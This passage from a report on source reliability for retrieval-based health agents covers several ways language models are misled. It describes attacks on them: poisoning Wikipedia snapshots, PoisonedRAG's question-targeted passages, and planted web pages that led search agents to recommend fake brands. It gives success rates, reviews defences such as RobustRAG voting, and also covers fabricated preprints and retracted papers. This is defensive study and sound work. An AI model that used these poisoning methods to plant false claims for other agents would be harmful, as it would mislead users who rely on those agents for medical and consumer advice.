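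The other method targets Wikipedia's snapshots, complete copies made twice a month that developers usually train on instead of the live site. If someone edited an article just before it was copied, the edit would stay in the snapshot even if editors removed it from the site minutes later. Because the timing was predictable, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have put false edits into 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits, and they consider such high rates unlikely in practice because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusers.

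Six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from each image that no longer match if the image changes. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. But three large datasets published after their paper first appeared still lacked hashes. The researchers also notified Wikipedia and suggested copying articles in random order or delaying each snapshot's release until editors had time to correct it. They do not report that Wikipedia has adopted either suggestion.

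Hash checks can also discard usable data. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard all the others, though most had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing.

A maintainer may approve a site months before an agent reads it, and the content can change in between. Checking the content against a hash recorded at approval would work well for a document that should never change, such as a PDF of a particular edition of a guideline. It would be of little use for a web page that an agency keeps up to date, because every legitimate correction would fail the check.

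### Text written to be retrieved

A false page on a listed site affects the agent's answer only if the search retrieves it and the model relies on it. PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2024, addresses both conditions by adding a few passages to a large document collection, each passage worded to match a particular question and support a false answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that names Mount Fuji as the world's highest mountain.

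Xiang and colleagues tested the attack with one poisoned passage among ten. Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave the attacker's answer to 80% of questions in a set about current events and 37% in a set of ordinary search queries. These tests assumed that the attacker could get a passage to the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that this assumption is often unrealistic for a curated collection, and the same applies to a well-chosen allowlist.

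In *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran queries based on 100 known malicious sites through seven commercial search products, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Copilot. They rated 47% of the responses as risky, and 34% cited a malicious site directly. The risk was lower when they asked in natural language than when they entered a site's address. However, they had removed cases where hackers put a page on an otherwise harmless domain, which are the cases an allowlist would miss. A list of reputable sites would probably have excluded nearly everything in their sample.

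*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a consumer-protection investigation by a television program in March 2026. The program's makers invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials across the live web. Several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top recommendations.

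Bi and colleagues studied this kind of attack in a controlled setting, with ten agents, 72,039 real web pages and 770 planted pages recommending fake brands. They kept the false claim the same and changed only how the pages presented it. For four of the agents, the table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent recommended the fake brand, counting only runs in which it saw a planted page.

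| Model | Bare claim | Claim within a guide or review | Claim with fake supporting evidence | Fake evidence, after a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | 39% | 52% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33% | 48% | 47% | 43% |
| Kimi-K3 | 38% | 32% | 36% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 60% | 59% | 69% | 60% |

A warning about manipulated content helped some models a lot and others hardly at all. Across all ten models, agents found independent evidence about the fake brand in about 2% of runs without the warning and 17% with it. The share was the same however the planted pages presented the claim, but warned agents still recommended the brand more often when the pages had fake evidence (39%) than when they made a bare claim (29%). In the two models tested with and without reasoning, letting the model reason before it answered lowered the recommendation rate by 9 to 20 percentage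 points.

The questions were about products, and agents may well be more careful with medical ones. But even fairly strong models were bad at judging planted pages from their content. An allowlist would block a fake "official" page at an unlisted address, however convincing. If the same page were on a hijacked subdomain of a listed agency, the list would let it through and the agent would have to rely on its own judgment.

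Planted datasets are also a danger. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) describes a test in which one fully corrupted the work of three AI research systems in about half of all runs, or 59% counting partial successes. When the attack failed, it was often because the systems' search queries were too simple or too complicated to find the dataset. Prompting the systems to be more critical reduced the download rate from 91% of runs to 77%. But many of the attack's failures under that prompt occurred because the systems never downloaded the dataset, not because they examined and rejected it.

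### Answering from each passage separately

The main defense against a few poisoned passages is to keep them from influencing how the model reads the others. Normally an agent puts all the retrieved text into one prompt, where a single bad passage can override nine good ones. RobustRAG, Xiang and colleagues' method, has the model answer from each passage or small group of passages separately and then combines the answers, so a poisoned passage can corrupt only the answer from its own passage or group.

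For a yes-or-no question, an agent can combine the answers from separate passages by majority vote. Suppose it retrieves five passages about whether a vaccine is safe during pregnancy, and an attacker controls two of them. If the other three all lead the model to the right answer, that answer wins three to two, whatever the attacker writes. In general, the right answer wins if it gets more votes than there are poisoned or mistaken passages. Passages that don't address the question should produce an "I don't know", which counts for neither side.

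| Poisoned passages | Other passages | Votes, right to wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 right | 3–2 | right |
| 2 | 2 right, 1 irrelevant | 2–2 | tie |
| 2 | 2 right, 1 out of date | 2–3 | wrong |
| 3 | 2 right | 2–3 | wrong |

The second and third rows probably show the most common problem in practice. The vote tolerates two poisoned passages only if the other three are all useful, and search results often include irrelevant or old pages.

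Answers to open-ended questions have to be counted differently, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One of RobustRAG's methods extracts keywords from each separate answer, discards those that appear in too few answers, and has the model write a final answer from the rest. Another combines the model's predictions from each passage to choose each next word.

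This approach is appealing because, for some questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove that the answer stays correct no matter what an attacker writes in one of the ten passages. With Mistral-7B, this guarantee covered 71% of multiple-choice questions, while accuracy without an attack was 81%. It covered only 26–38% of questions with short free-form answers across the two models in their main test. Actual attacks succeeded much less often than this worst case allows. On the current-events questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate against Mistral-7B fell from 80% to 15% or less. The method took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

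The guarantee fails once half the passages are poisoned, because the useful ones cannot outnumber them. The method also does not suit questions that require combining several passages. If one page gives the dose by age and another gives the exception for children with a weak immune system, neither page alone is enough to answer correctly. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones and voting on each, but did not test this.

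One newer version, *PRA-RAG* (2026), draws several sets of three passages from those retrieved and combines the model's internal representations of them before answering. Its standard test is a fairly mild attack, with only one poisoned text among eight.

Allowing one vote per publisher would be safer than allowing one per passage. The health coach described earlier cuts pages into 800-character pieces, so a single hijacked page could supply three of the five passages and win the vote. Suppose, for illustration, that each passage has a 5% chance of being wrong and is otherwise right. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least three of the five are wrong is about 0.1%. If all five come from the same compromised site and are right or wrong together, that chance is still 5%.

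This puts voting somewhat at odds with a strict allowlist. The list makes it harder for an attacker to fill the search results, but it also leaves fewer publishers to vote. If only one listed site describes a rare side effect, the agent has no second source to compare and has to accept or reject that page on its own.

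## Preprints and fabricated papers in the scientific record

An outsider can also put a false claim on a reputable scientific site by submitting it as a paper. They don't need to hijack a subdomain, because preprint servers are meant to publish manuscripts before peer review.

### What a preprint server checks

Preprints.org, a free server backed by the publisher MDPI, describes its process in *How it works*. Staff and active researchers check each submission's basic scientific content, its author's background and its compliance with ethical standards, usually in less than 24 hours. The server then posts the paper and registers a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes the paper easy to cite. The process does not include peer review, in which independent experts assess a paper's methods and results for a journal.

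Volunteer experts moderate submissions to arXiv, the main server for physics, mathematics and computer science. They can decline a paper for plagiarism, falsified content or a lack of originality, but arXiv says this is not peer review either. Neither server describes asking authors for raw data or repeating their analysis, so a moderator can reject invented results only if the manuscript itself contains signs of fabrication.

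A single allowlist entry for arXiv admits a large amount of unreviewed work. The site's *Monthly Submissions* page showed a total of 2,980,812 papers as of March 12, 2026.

Leaving preprint servers off an allowlist doesn't necessarily keep preprints out. Papers on Preprints.org also appear in Google Scholar, in the biomedical database Europe PMC and in OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of research. An agent that is allowed to search Europe PMC can find preprints there alongside peer-reviewed papers.

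Servers sometimes withdraw a paper after posting it. Preprints.org posted *Synthetic mRNA Vaccines and Transcriptomic Dysregulation* (2025), by von Ranke, Zhang and colleagues, which claimed evidence of cancers after vaccination. The server then withdrew the paper at the request of its own advisory board, deleting the text and leaving the title with a notice. The biology server bioRxiv instead keeps a withdrawn manuscript readable in the article's history, according to its *Preprint withdrawals* (2023), so an agent with an old link to the manuscript itself might never see the notice.

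### The bixonimania experiment

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students where language models get their information. In early 2024, her team invented bixonimania, a condition with sore eyes and discolored eyelids, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. The team put two posts about it on the blogging site Medium and two papers on Preprints.org.

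The papers contained many clues that they were fake, which Osmanovic Thunström described in a Scientific American interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, had a name that Google Translate renders as "the Lying Loser", and worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. According to the methods section, the entire paper and its 50 participants were made up. The authors thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their lab and acknowledged funding from the Sideshow Bob Foundation. The disease's name was also wrong, because doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions.

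Chatbots still described bixonimania, an invented disease, as real. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini said excessive blue light caused it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to descriptions of eyelid discoloration from blue light.

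Osmanovic Thunström says that when she gave a chatbot only symptoms, it first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out the common explanations and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

The claim then appeared in Cureus, a high-volume, peer-reviewed medical journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reported on 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes. One sentence in its discussion described bixonimania as an emerging condition and cited the second fake preprint.

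| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 16, 2024 | First blog post |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT describe the disease |
| April 26, 2024 | First preprint |
| May 6, 2024 | Second preprint |
| November 27, 2024 | Cureus publishes the article that cites the second preprint |
| March 30, 2026 | Cureus retracts the article |
| April 7, 2026 | The journal Nature reports on the experiment |
| April 10, 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the second preprint |

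According to the journal's notice, *Retraction* (2026), the article contained three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and the editors no longer trusted the work. The authors disagreed with the retraction. Preprints.org also took down both fake papers. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, had been online for 23 months, and the site's notice gives "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason for its removal.

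### Blog posts or preprints?

The chatbots' April 2024 answers more likely came from the first blog post, which had been public since mid-March, than from the fake preprints. The first preprint went up only four days before the end of April, and the second did not exist yet.

For those early answers, the chatbots more likely found the blog posts by searching the web than learned about them in training. Developers usually need months to train and release a model, so text from March could hardly have been in the training data of a chatbot in use in April. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment mainly with training data in mind, but she also notes that these systems take in information from the internet in real time.

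Some answers may have had no source. If a user asks about bixonimania by name, a model may make up an answer based on the word alone. Copilot's remark contains nothing specific to the invented disease. Gemini's mention of blue light is better evidence that it had drawn on a source, unless the question had mentioned blue light. The team could have tested this by asking about one invented disease that it had never published and another that it had described only in preprints. Neither Scientific American nor Smithsonian magazine reports such a comparison.

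The April answers therefore support the case for allowlists more than the case against them, because a list of medical sites would have excluded Medium. The preprints most clearly affected the Cureus article, which cites one of them.

The Cureus article may in turn have influenced later chatbot answers. *Should you trust an AI doctor?* (2026), from the advocacy group American Council on Science and Health, reports that in March 2026 ChatGPT called bixonimania probably made up, and days later described it as a "proposed new subtype of periorbital melanosis". The Cureus article also uses "periorbital melanosis" for dark circles, while the title of the preprint it cited uses "periorbital hyperpigmentation". The match is only a weak clue because the two terms are synonyms.

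### How a false claim gains standing

The bixonimania case suggests a route by which a false claim could reach an agent that reads only reputable sources:

1. An author posts the claim on a preprint server, which gives it a DOI.
2. Google Scholar and other indexes list the preprint alongside reviewed papers.
3. A later paper cites the preprint, and the journal's reviewers let the citation through.
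4. A respected database adds the later paper.
5. An agent searches the database, finds the claim and cites the reviewed paper.

Step 3 probably does the most damage, because the warnings get lost. Anyone who opened the preprint could read that it was made up, but the Cureus article described the disease only as "an emerging form of POM [periorbital melanosis] linked to blue light exposure". The article was also on PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's archive of full papers, at an address ending in nih.gov. An agent limited to .gov sites could have retrieved that description and truthfully reported that it came from a peer-reviewed journal on a government site.

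There is good evidence that fabricated work gets into indexes (steps 2 and 4). In *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, Haider, Söderström and colleagues (2024) searched for stock phrases that ChatGPT produces, such as a reference to its last knowledge update, and found 139 papers with signs of undisclosed machine writing. More than half were about health, the environment or computing, and 19 were in indexed journals. The search could find only papers that still contained these phrases, so it is a poor basis for estimating the total.

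More selective indexes have also let in fakes. A hijacked journal is a fraudulent copy of a real one, with the same title and registration number, whose operators collect publication fees. *Challenges posed by hijacked journals in Scopus* (Abalkina, 2024) identified 67 that had got into Scopus, a major commercial index, since 2013. In some cases, Scopus listed the fake journal's papers under the real journal's name. In others, it linked to the fake journal's website instead of the real one. A maintainer who copied journal addresses from Scopus could have put a fraudulent site on an allowlist. By May 2024, a checker run by Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retractions, listed more than 250 hijacked journals.

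Indexes also drop genuine journals. Ernst (2026) notes in *Cureus is a very strange journal* that Cureus published about 50,000 papers in 2025 and that Clarivate has since removed it from its index, Web of Science. An allowlist based on an old copy of that index would still include Cureus.

Step 5 has the weakest evidence. Osmanovic Thunström believes the journal citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. This is plausible, but she gives no measurements from before and after the article appeared.

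### References to papers that don't exist

Fabricated references are easier to count than fabricated results, because anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists. Language models fabricate many references when they write from memory. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models, which invented between 14% and 95% of the citations they gave.

In the largest audit of medical papers, a team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University examined about 2.5 million articles in PubMed Central. The team checked 97 million references that had a DOI or PubMed number and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Topaz told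 ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers remained uncorrected.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives the system's precision as 91%, so about 9% of the flags were probably mistaken. The audit did not measure how many fabricated references it missed, and could not determine whether AI, deliberate fraud or paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) had produced them.

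Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched several databases for the titles of 111 million references from three preprint servers and PubMed Central. They measured how far the share with no match had risen since before language models came into wide use, treating the old rate as ordinary error and the excess as a sign of AI. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science and law. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 of these excess references in 2025.

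The two audits' results differ by far more than their headline figures show. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly one fabricated reference for every seven papers. Topaz's figures for 2025 imply about one for every 300 papers. Part of the gap must exist because Topaz's team checked only references with an identifier, which invented papers often lack. If authors now cite more obscure works than they used to, Zhao and colleagues may also have counted some real ones as fabricated because their databases don't cover them.

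Errors made by a tool that detects fabricated references can far outnumber the fabricated references themselves. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) first reported that 17% of references in a set of AI survey papers were fabricated, but found a rate of about 0.14% after rereading the reference lists from the original source files.

Existing software is therefore not ready to reject papers automatically. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five tools on 104 references from three documents, after checking by hand that 33 were problematic and 71 were fine:

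| Tool | Problematic references caught, of 33 | Good references flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

A much larger share of RefChecker's flags would be wrong in practice, because fabricated references are rare. If 27 of 10,000 references were fabricated and RefChecker performed as it did in this test, it would catch about 26 of them but also flag about 5,060 good ones, so only about one flag in 200 would be right. The true figure could be quite different, because the test was small and a PDF that the software reads badly can produce many false flags, but a person would still have to check the flags.

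Even a perfect reference checker would have passed the bixonimania reference, because the preprint existed, its DOI worked and its title matched. Somebody had to read the paper to catch the problem.

### What servers and journals catch

Zhao and colleagues also measured how well moderation and peer review filter out nonexistent references. The rate of these references was 4.5 times as high in 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected as in accepted ones. Moderators were evidently turning away worse papers, but an estimated 78.8% of the nonexistent references still got through. The researchers then followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the nonexistent references remained, which makes a reviewed paper only slightly safer than a preprint for this kind of error.

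Selective conferences also miss invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers containing them at three leading language-technology conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025.

arXiv has tightened its rules several times in response to a surge of machine-written submissions:

- In late 2025, its computer science section began requiring proof that a reviewed venue had accepted a survey article, as The Decoder reported.
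- Since January 21, 2026, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field. An email address from a reputable institution used to be enough, according to Library Learning Space (2026).
- In May 2026, it announced a one-year ban for authors who leave clear evidence that they did not check a model's output. 404 Media lists invented references and leftover chatbot remarks among the examples.

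The endorsement rule would make a hoax by an invented author harder, because a real researcher would have to vouch for it. The ban mostly punishes carelessness, and someone who fabricates data but checks the references would leave no evidence of that. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) doubt that arXiv can enforce the ban at scale. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that detection tools go out of date quickly as AI improves and authors adapt. These changes apply only to arXiv, and the bixonimania papers were on a different server.

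### How much papers change before publication

Most preprints that reach a journal keep their conclusions. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared biomedical preprints from the first four months of 2020 with the journal versions. The conclusions in the abstract changed in 17.2% of papers about COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others. Most of these changes made a claim stronger or weaker without reversing it.

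Janda, Khetpal and colleagues (2022) compared 547 clinical studies on medRxiv, a preprint server for medicine, with their journal versions. About 96% kept the same overall interpretation, but the numbers for the main outcome matched in only about 81%. An agent that quotes an exact effect size from a preprint is therefore less reliable than one that reports the general finding.

Both comparisons leave out preprints that no journal published, which are presumably worse on average. Neither sample would have included the bixonimania papers. A preprint and its published version can also contain the same error, as they did when false references survived into publication.

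### Banning, labelling or asking for a second source

The usual objection to excluding preprint servers from an allowlist is that some findings are too valuable to wait for journal publication. A preprint from the British RECOVERY trial, posted on June 22, 2020, showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators from about 41% to 29%. The journal version came out on July 17, so a ban on preprints would have hidden the detailed results from agents for 25 days.

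This example is a little weaker than it looks, because British health officials had already told hospitals about the treatment on June 16, when the researchers announced their findings. An agent limited to government health sites could have learned that the drug worked before the preprint appeared, though it would not have had the full data.

The objection is much stronger in mathematics and computer science, where researchers post most new work on arXiv first and some important papers never appear in a journal. An agent that answers questions about current AI research without using arXiv would miss a large part of the field.

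Labelling keeps the preprints available but marks them as unreviewed, so the model can hedge or prefer a published version. If an agent splits pages into pieces, as the health coach does, software has to attach the label to each piece. Otherwise, only the first piece would include a notice from the top of the page.

The agent could instead accept a claim only if a second independent source supports it. Independence is the hard part here, because the Cureus article and the preprint look like two sources for bixonimania but the article only repeats the preprint. The agent would have to follow the reference and notice that both lead back to the same invented patients. The three policies would have treated the cases in this section quite differently:

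| Case | Ban preprint servers | Label preprints | Require a second independent source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bixonimania preprint | blocked | admitted as unreviewed | claim rejected |
| Cureus article citing it | admitted | admitted as reviewed | claim rejected, if the agent traces the citation |
| Dexamethasone preprint | blocked for 25 days | admitted as unreviewed | claim held back until another source confirms it |
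| New and correct proof on arXiv | blocked, perhaps for years | admitted as unreviewed | often held back |

Only the second-source rule deals with the Cureus article, since the other two accept anything a journal has reviewed. It is also the slowest to accept a true discovery. RECOVERY was by far the largest trial of its kind, and a strict version of the rule would have made an agent wait for smaller studies to confirm its findings.

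How much weight an agent should give preprints depends a lot on the question. A parent asking about a vaccine schedule needs a health authority's current recommendation, and an agent that ignores all preprints would lose almost nothing. For a doctor asking about a treatment for a new disease, a labelled preprint from a large trial may be the best evidence available. An agent should give very little weight to a strange diagnosis that traces back to one unreviewed paper.

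## Retracted papers and the guidelines built on them

A retracted paper usually stays at its old address. In March 2026, Cureus retracted the article that cited bixonimania, but a list of approved domains treats the article the same way as before. An agent has to find out about the retraction to avoid relying on the article. A retracted trial can also mislead an agent indirectly, because its numbers can remain in reviews and guidelines that nobody has retracted or corrected.

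### Retraction numbers and delays

The main public record of retractions is the Retraction Watch Database, which listed more than 68,000 in November 2026, according to Retraction Watch. It had about 63,000 in February, according to the library website of TUHH (2026), a technical university in Hamburg. The record year was 2023, with more than 10,000 retractions. Publishers often retract papers in batches after an investigation, and there were 1,400 retractions in one day, according to a Retraction Watch headline from late 2026.

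Retractions are still rare. According to The Scientist, they have made up less than 1% of the biomedical literature in every year since 2005.

Retractions typically come about 2.4 years after publication, according to Retraction Watch data cited in a Chinese news report, *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026). In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) found a median delay of 21.3 months for retracted clinical trials, but a quarter took about seven and a half years or more. One trial of a vitamin D drug in stroke patients came out in 1997, and the journal retracted it in April 2019.

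Nobody knows how much of this time passes after a journal learns of a problem, because journals rarely disclose when they found out. A November 2026 report from the US National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* project recommends that they disclose this date. It also recommends that editors finish most reviews of complaints about a single paper within 12 weeks, and nearly all within six months. Existing guidelines for publishers call only for a prompt response.

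The committee behind the report also wanted to make it easier for authors to correct honest mistakes, since many associate retraction with misconduct. In Xu and colleagues' sample, authors initiated only 9% of the retractions, while journals initiated 85%.

### Where the notice gets lost

A retraction normally begins with a notice in the journal. The publisher should link the notice to the paper and mark the paper's web page and PDF as retracted. It should also report the retraction to Crossref, which registers DOIs for most journals, so other software can look it up. PubMed adds its own link between the notice and the paper's record.

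Retraction Watch compiles its database separately, drawing on journals, institutions' reports, social media and tips. *Predicting retracted research* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2025) explains that Crossref now includes this data in its results when software looks up a DOI. An agent can therefore get both the publisher's report and Retraction Watch's record from Crossref.

The retraction notice can go missing at several points. Some journals remove a paper without publishing a notice, which researchers call a "stealth retraction", so Crossref and PubMed have nothing to link to.

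Databases also miss existing retraction notices. *An investigation into the impact and implications of published papers* (Avenell, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) followed 12 trials by one Japanese research group, all with data on hip fractures. Journals retracted them between June 2016 and April 2019. In July 2019, both PubMed and Ovid Medline, a commercial service with much of the same content, marked seven as retracted. PubMed alone marked two more. Neither marked the other three, although a journal had retracted one of them almost two years earlier.

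OpenAlex, the open catalogue of research, had a smaller gap in July 2024. It had no retraction label on 7.5% of the papers in Fletcher and Stevenson's dataset that Retraction Watch listed as retracted. Adding Retraction Watch's data to Crossref should reduce such mismatches.

Copies of retracted papers are the hardest to keep up to date. A PDF in a university repository or a page in an agent's cache does not change when the publisher marks the original as retracted.

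Later papers rarely pass on the warning either. Fletcher and Stevenson cite an analysis of 7,813 retracted papers, in which only 5.4% of the passages citing those papers reflected the retraction. Avenell and colleagues checked 40 publications that cited the fracture trials after their retraction, and 34 expressed no concern. According to *Beyond retractions*, a commentary from the publisher of the BMJ, citations to a retracted paper decline by only 6.9% a year. An agent that judges a paper by its citations would therefore usually see no sign of a problem.

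### How AI tools handle retracted papers

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. They used 15 retracted papers, of which ten were the most cited and five were the most recent retractions as of May 2025. For each paper, they asked every tool to do five things:

1. Give an overview of publications on the paper's keywords.
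2. List relevant articles on the same topic.
3. Summarize the paper, given its title and authors.
4. Say whether the paper has been retracted.
5. Explain why it was retracted.

A tool made an error on the first three tasks if it used the retracted paper without a warning. Calling the paper "controversial" or "heavily criticized" did not count as a warning.

| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct, of 15 | Papers used without warning in an overview, of 15 |
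|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools that did worst are designed for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of them rely on their own databases, which may not regularly add updates from PubMed or Crossref, but their test could not establish the cause. They also tested OpenEvidence, the search service for health professionals, on the papers it covered. It did well on topic overviews but was poor at identifying retracted papers.

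Retracted papers are a problem even for strict allowlists. An index of scientific literature is about as selective as a list of sources gets, but retracted papers stay in it unmarked unless its operator flags or removes them.

The tools were also inconsistent. The researchers asked every question twice, and Consensus's second answer got a different rating on 19 of 75 questions. ChatGPT 4 was the most consistent, with two changes.

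A tool lost credit for a paper if it cited the paper in an overview, even if it recognized the retraction when asked about it. But a tool that failed to find the paper avoided an error in the overview, so the right-hand column probably overstates how well some tools did. The fifth question is easier than the fourth because it reveals that the paper was retracted.

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, turned the conclusion of each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers into a question. For instance, they asked which study had concluded that a particular stem-cell product might help treat a brain cancer.

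| Model | Answers based on a retracted paper, of 93 | Answers that mentioned the retraction | Answers with invented references |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

(The paper also gives 53 as the first figure for Grok 3. That can't be right, because Grok and ChatGPT had 59 retracted papers in common.)

Each question described a retracted paper, so the models were supposed to find it, but they should also have warned that it was retracted. ChatGPT left out that warning in 28 answers and Grok in 37. DeepSeek used a retracted paper only once, but it made up references in nearly all its other answers, so the low count doesn't show that it was cautious. None of the models called any of 20 unretracted papers retracted, so false alarms seem to be a much smaller problem than missed retractions.

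All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may well do better, especially if they open the journal's page and read the notice. But a model that can't see the notice has little evidence of a retraction, so looking up a paper's status is far more reliable than guessing it. Fletcher and Stevenson trained several models to predict retraction from a paper's text, authors, topic, year and citations. The best was right 68% of the time on a test set in which half the papers were retracted. If one paper in 500 were retracted, a model with the same error rates would flag about 3,270 of every 10,000 papers, and only 14 of those would be retracted.

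### From a retracted trial to a guideline

Guidelines often rely on systematic reviews, which combine the results of trials. A retracted trial can therefore influence a guideline that is current, official and published at the correct URL.

In a project called VITALITY, Xu and colleagues traced this path on a large scale. They identified 1,330 retracted randomized trials in the Retraction Watch Database, then searched the publications that cited them and found 847 systematic reviews that had included at least one of the trials in a meta-analysis. They recalculated each meta-analysis from the original data to check that they could reproduce the published result, then recalculated it without the retracted trials. They were able to do this for 3,902 meta-analyses.

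| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

A result changes direction if, for example, a treatment that had seemed to help now seems to do harm. A result is conventionally called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time.

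Only 312 of the 1,330 retracted trials were in any of the meta-analyses the team found, but each of those affected about 13 meta-analyses on average. In 5% of the affected meta-analyses, every trial had been retracted. About one in six came from Cochrane, an organization known for careful systematic reviews.

Of the 847 reviews, 38% came out after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials in them. A lookup before publication could have caught those retractions, although some of the searches may have ended before the retraction. The other 62% came out before any of their trials were retracted, so only a later check could have caught the problem.

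The 16% figure does not mean that 16% of the conclusions were false. Removing any trial leaves less data and more uncertainty, so some results would lose significance even if the missing trial were sound. Some of the retracted trials may also have had accurate data. In about a quarter of the meta-analyses, the reasons for retraction did not include a problem with the data, and removing the trials changed the results about as often as in the others.

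Xu and colleagues then looked at the 218 meta-analyses whose conclusions changed most. These came from 68 reviews, and 157 guideline documents had used evidence from those reviews. More than half of the documents were clinical guidelines, and most of the others were consensus statements. WHO and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centers, published some of the documents, and both could easily be on a medical allowlist.

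A guideline can use a review without relying on the part that was wrong. One review compared droperidol and granisetron, two drugs for nausea after surgery, and its result reversed without the retracted trials. A 2014 guideline for outpatient surgery cited the review but did not use that result. But the review also compared how often patients felt dizzy on droperidol and on a placebo, and all eight trials behind that comparison were retracted. The guideline described the safety of anti-nausea drugs as well established and pointed to "valid meta-analyses" as support.

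In another case, a 2019 fertility guideline recommended against offering letrozole-type drugs alone because they had no benefit over an older drug, clomiphene. One of the reviews it used had found no clear difference in the number of dominant egg follicles. Excluding one of the review's four trials, which had been retracted, left a small but statistically significant difference. The recommendation may still be correct, since more follicles do not necessarily mean more pregnancies. But an agent that quoted the guideline could not tell that part of the guideline's evidence had changed.

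### Why small meta-analyses suffer most

A common type of meta-analysis takes a weighted average of the trials' results, in which more precise trials get more weight. If trial *i* has result *x*ᵢ and standard error *s*ᵢ (a measure of its uncertainty), its weight is *w*ᵢ = 1/*s*ᵢ², and the pooled result is:

pooled result = (sum of *w*ᵢ × *x*ᵢ) / (sum of *w*ᵢ)

Suppose several trials, each with a standard error of one day, measure how many days a drug shortens an illness. The genuine trials average −0.4 days, meaning that patients on the drug were ill slightly longer. One fabricated trial reports that the drug shortens the illness by 5 days.

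| Trials in the meta-analysis | Pooled result with the fabricated trial (95% interval) | Pooled result without it (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (2 honest, 1 fabricated) | 1.40 days (0.27 to 2.53) | −0.40 days (−1.79 to 0.99) |
| 20 (19 honest, 1 fabricated) | −0.13 days (−0.57 to 0.31) | −0.40 days (−0.85 to 0.05) |

With three trials, the drug appears to have a statistically significant benefit, which comes entirely from the fabricated trial. With 20 trials, the same fabrication hides part of a possible harm but does not make the drug look useful.

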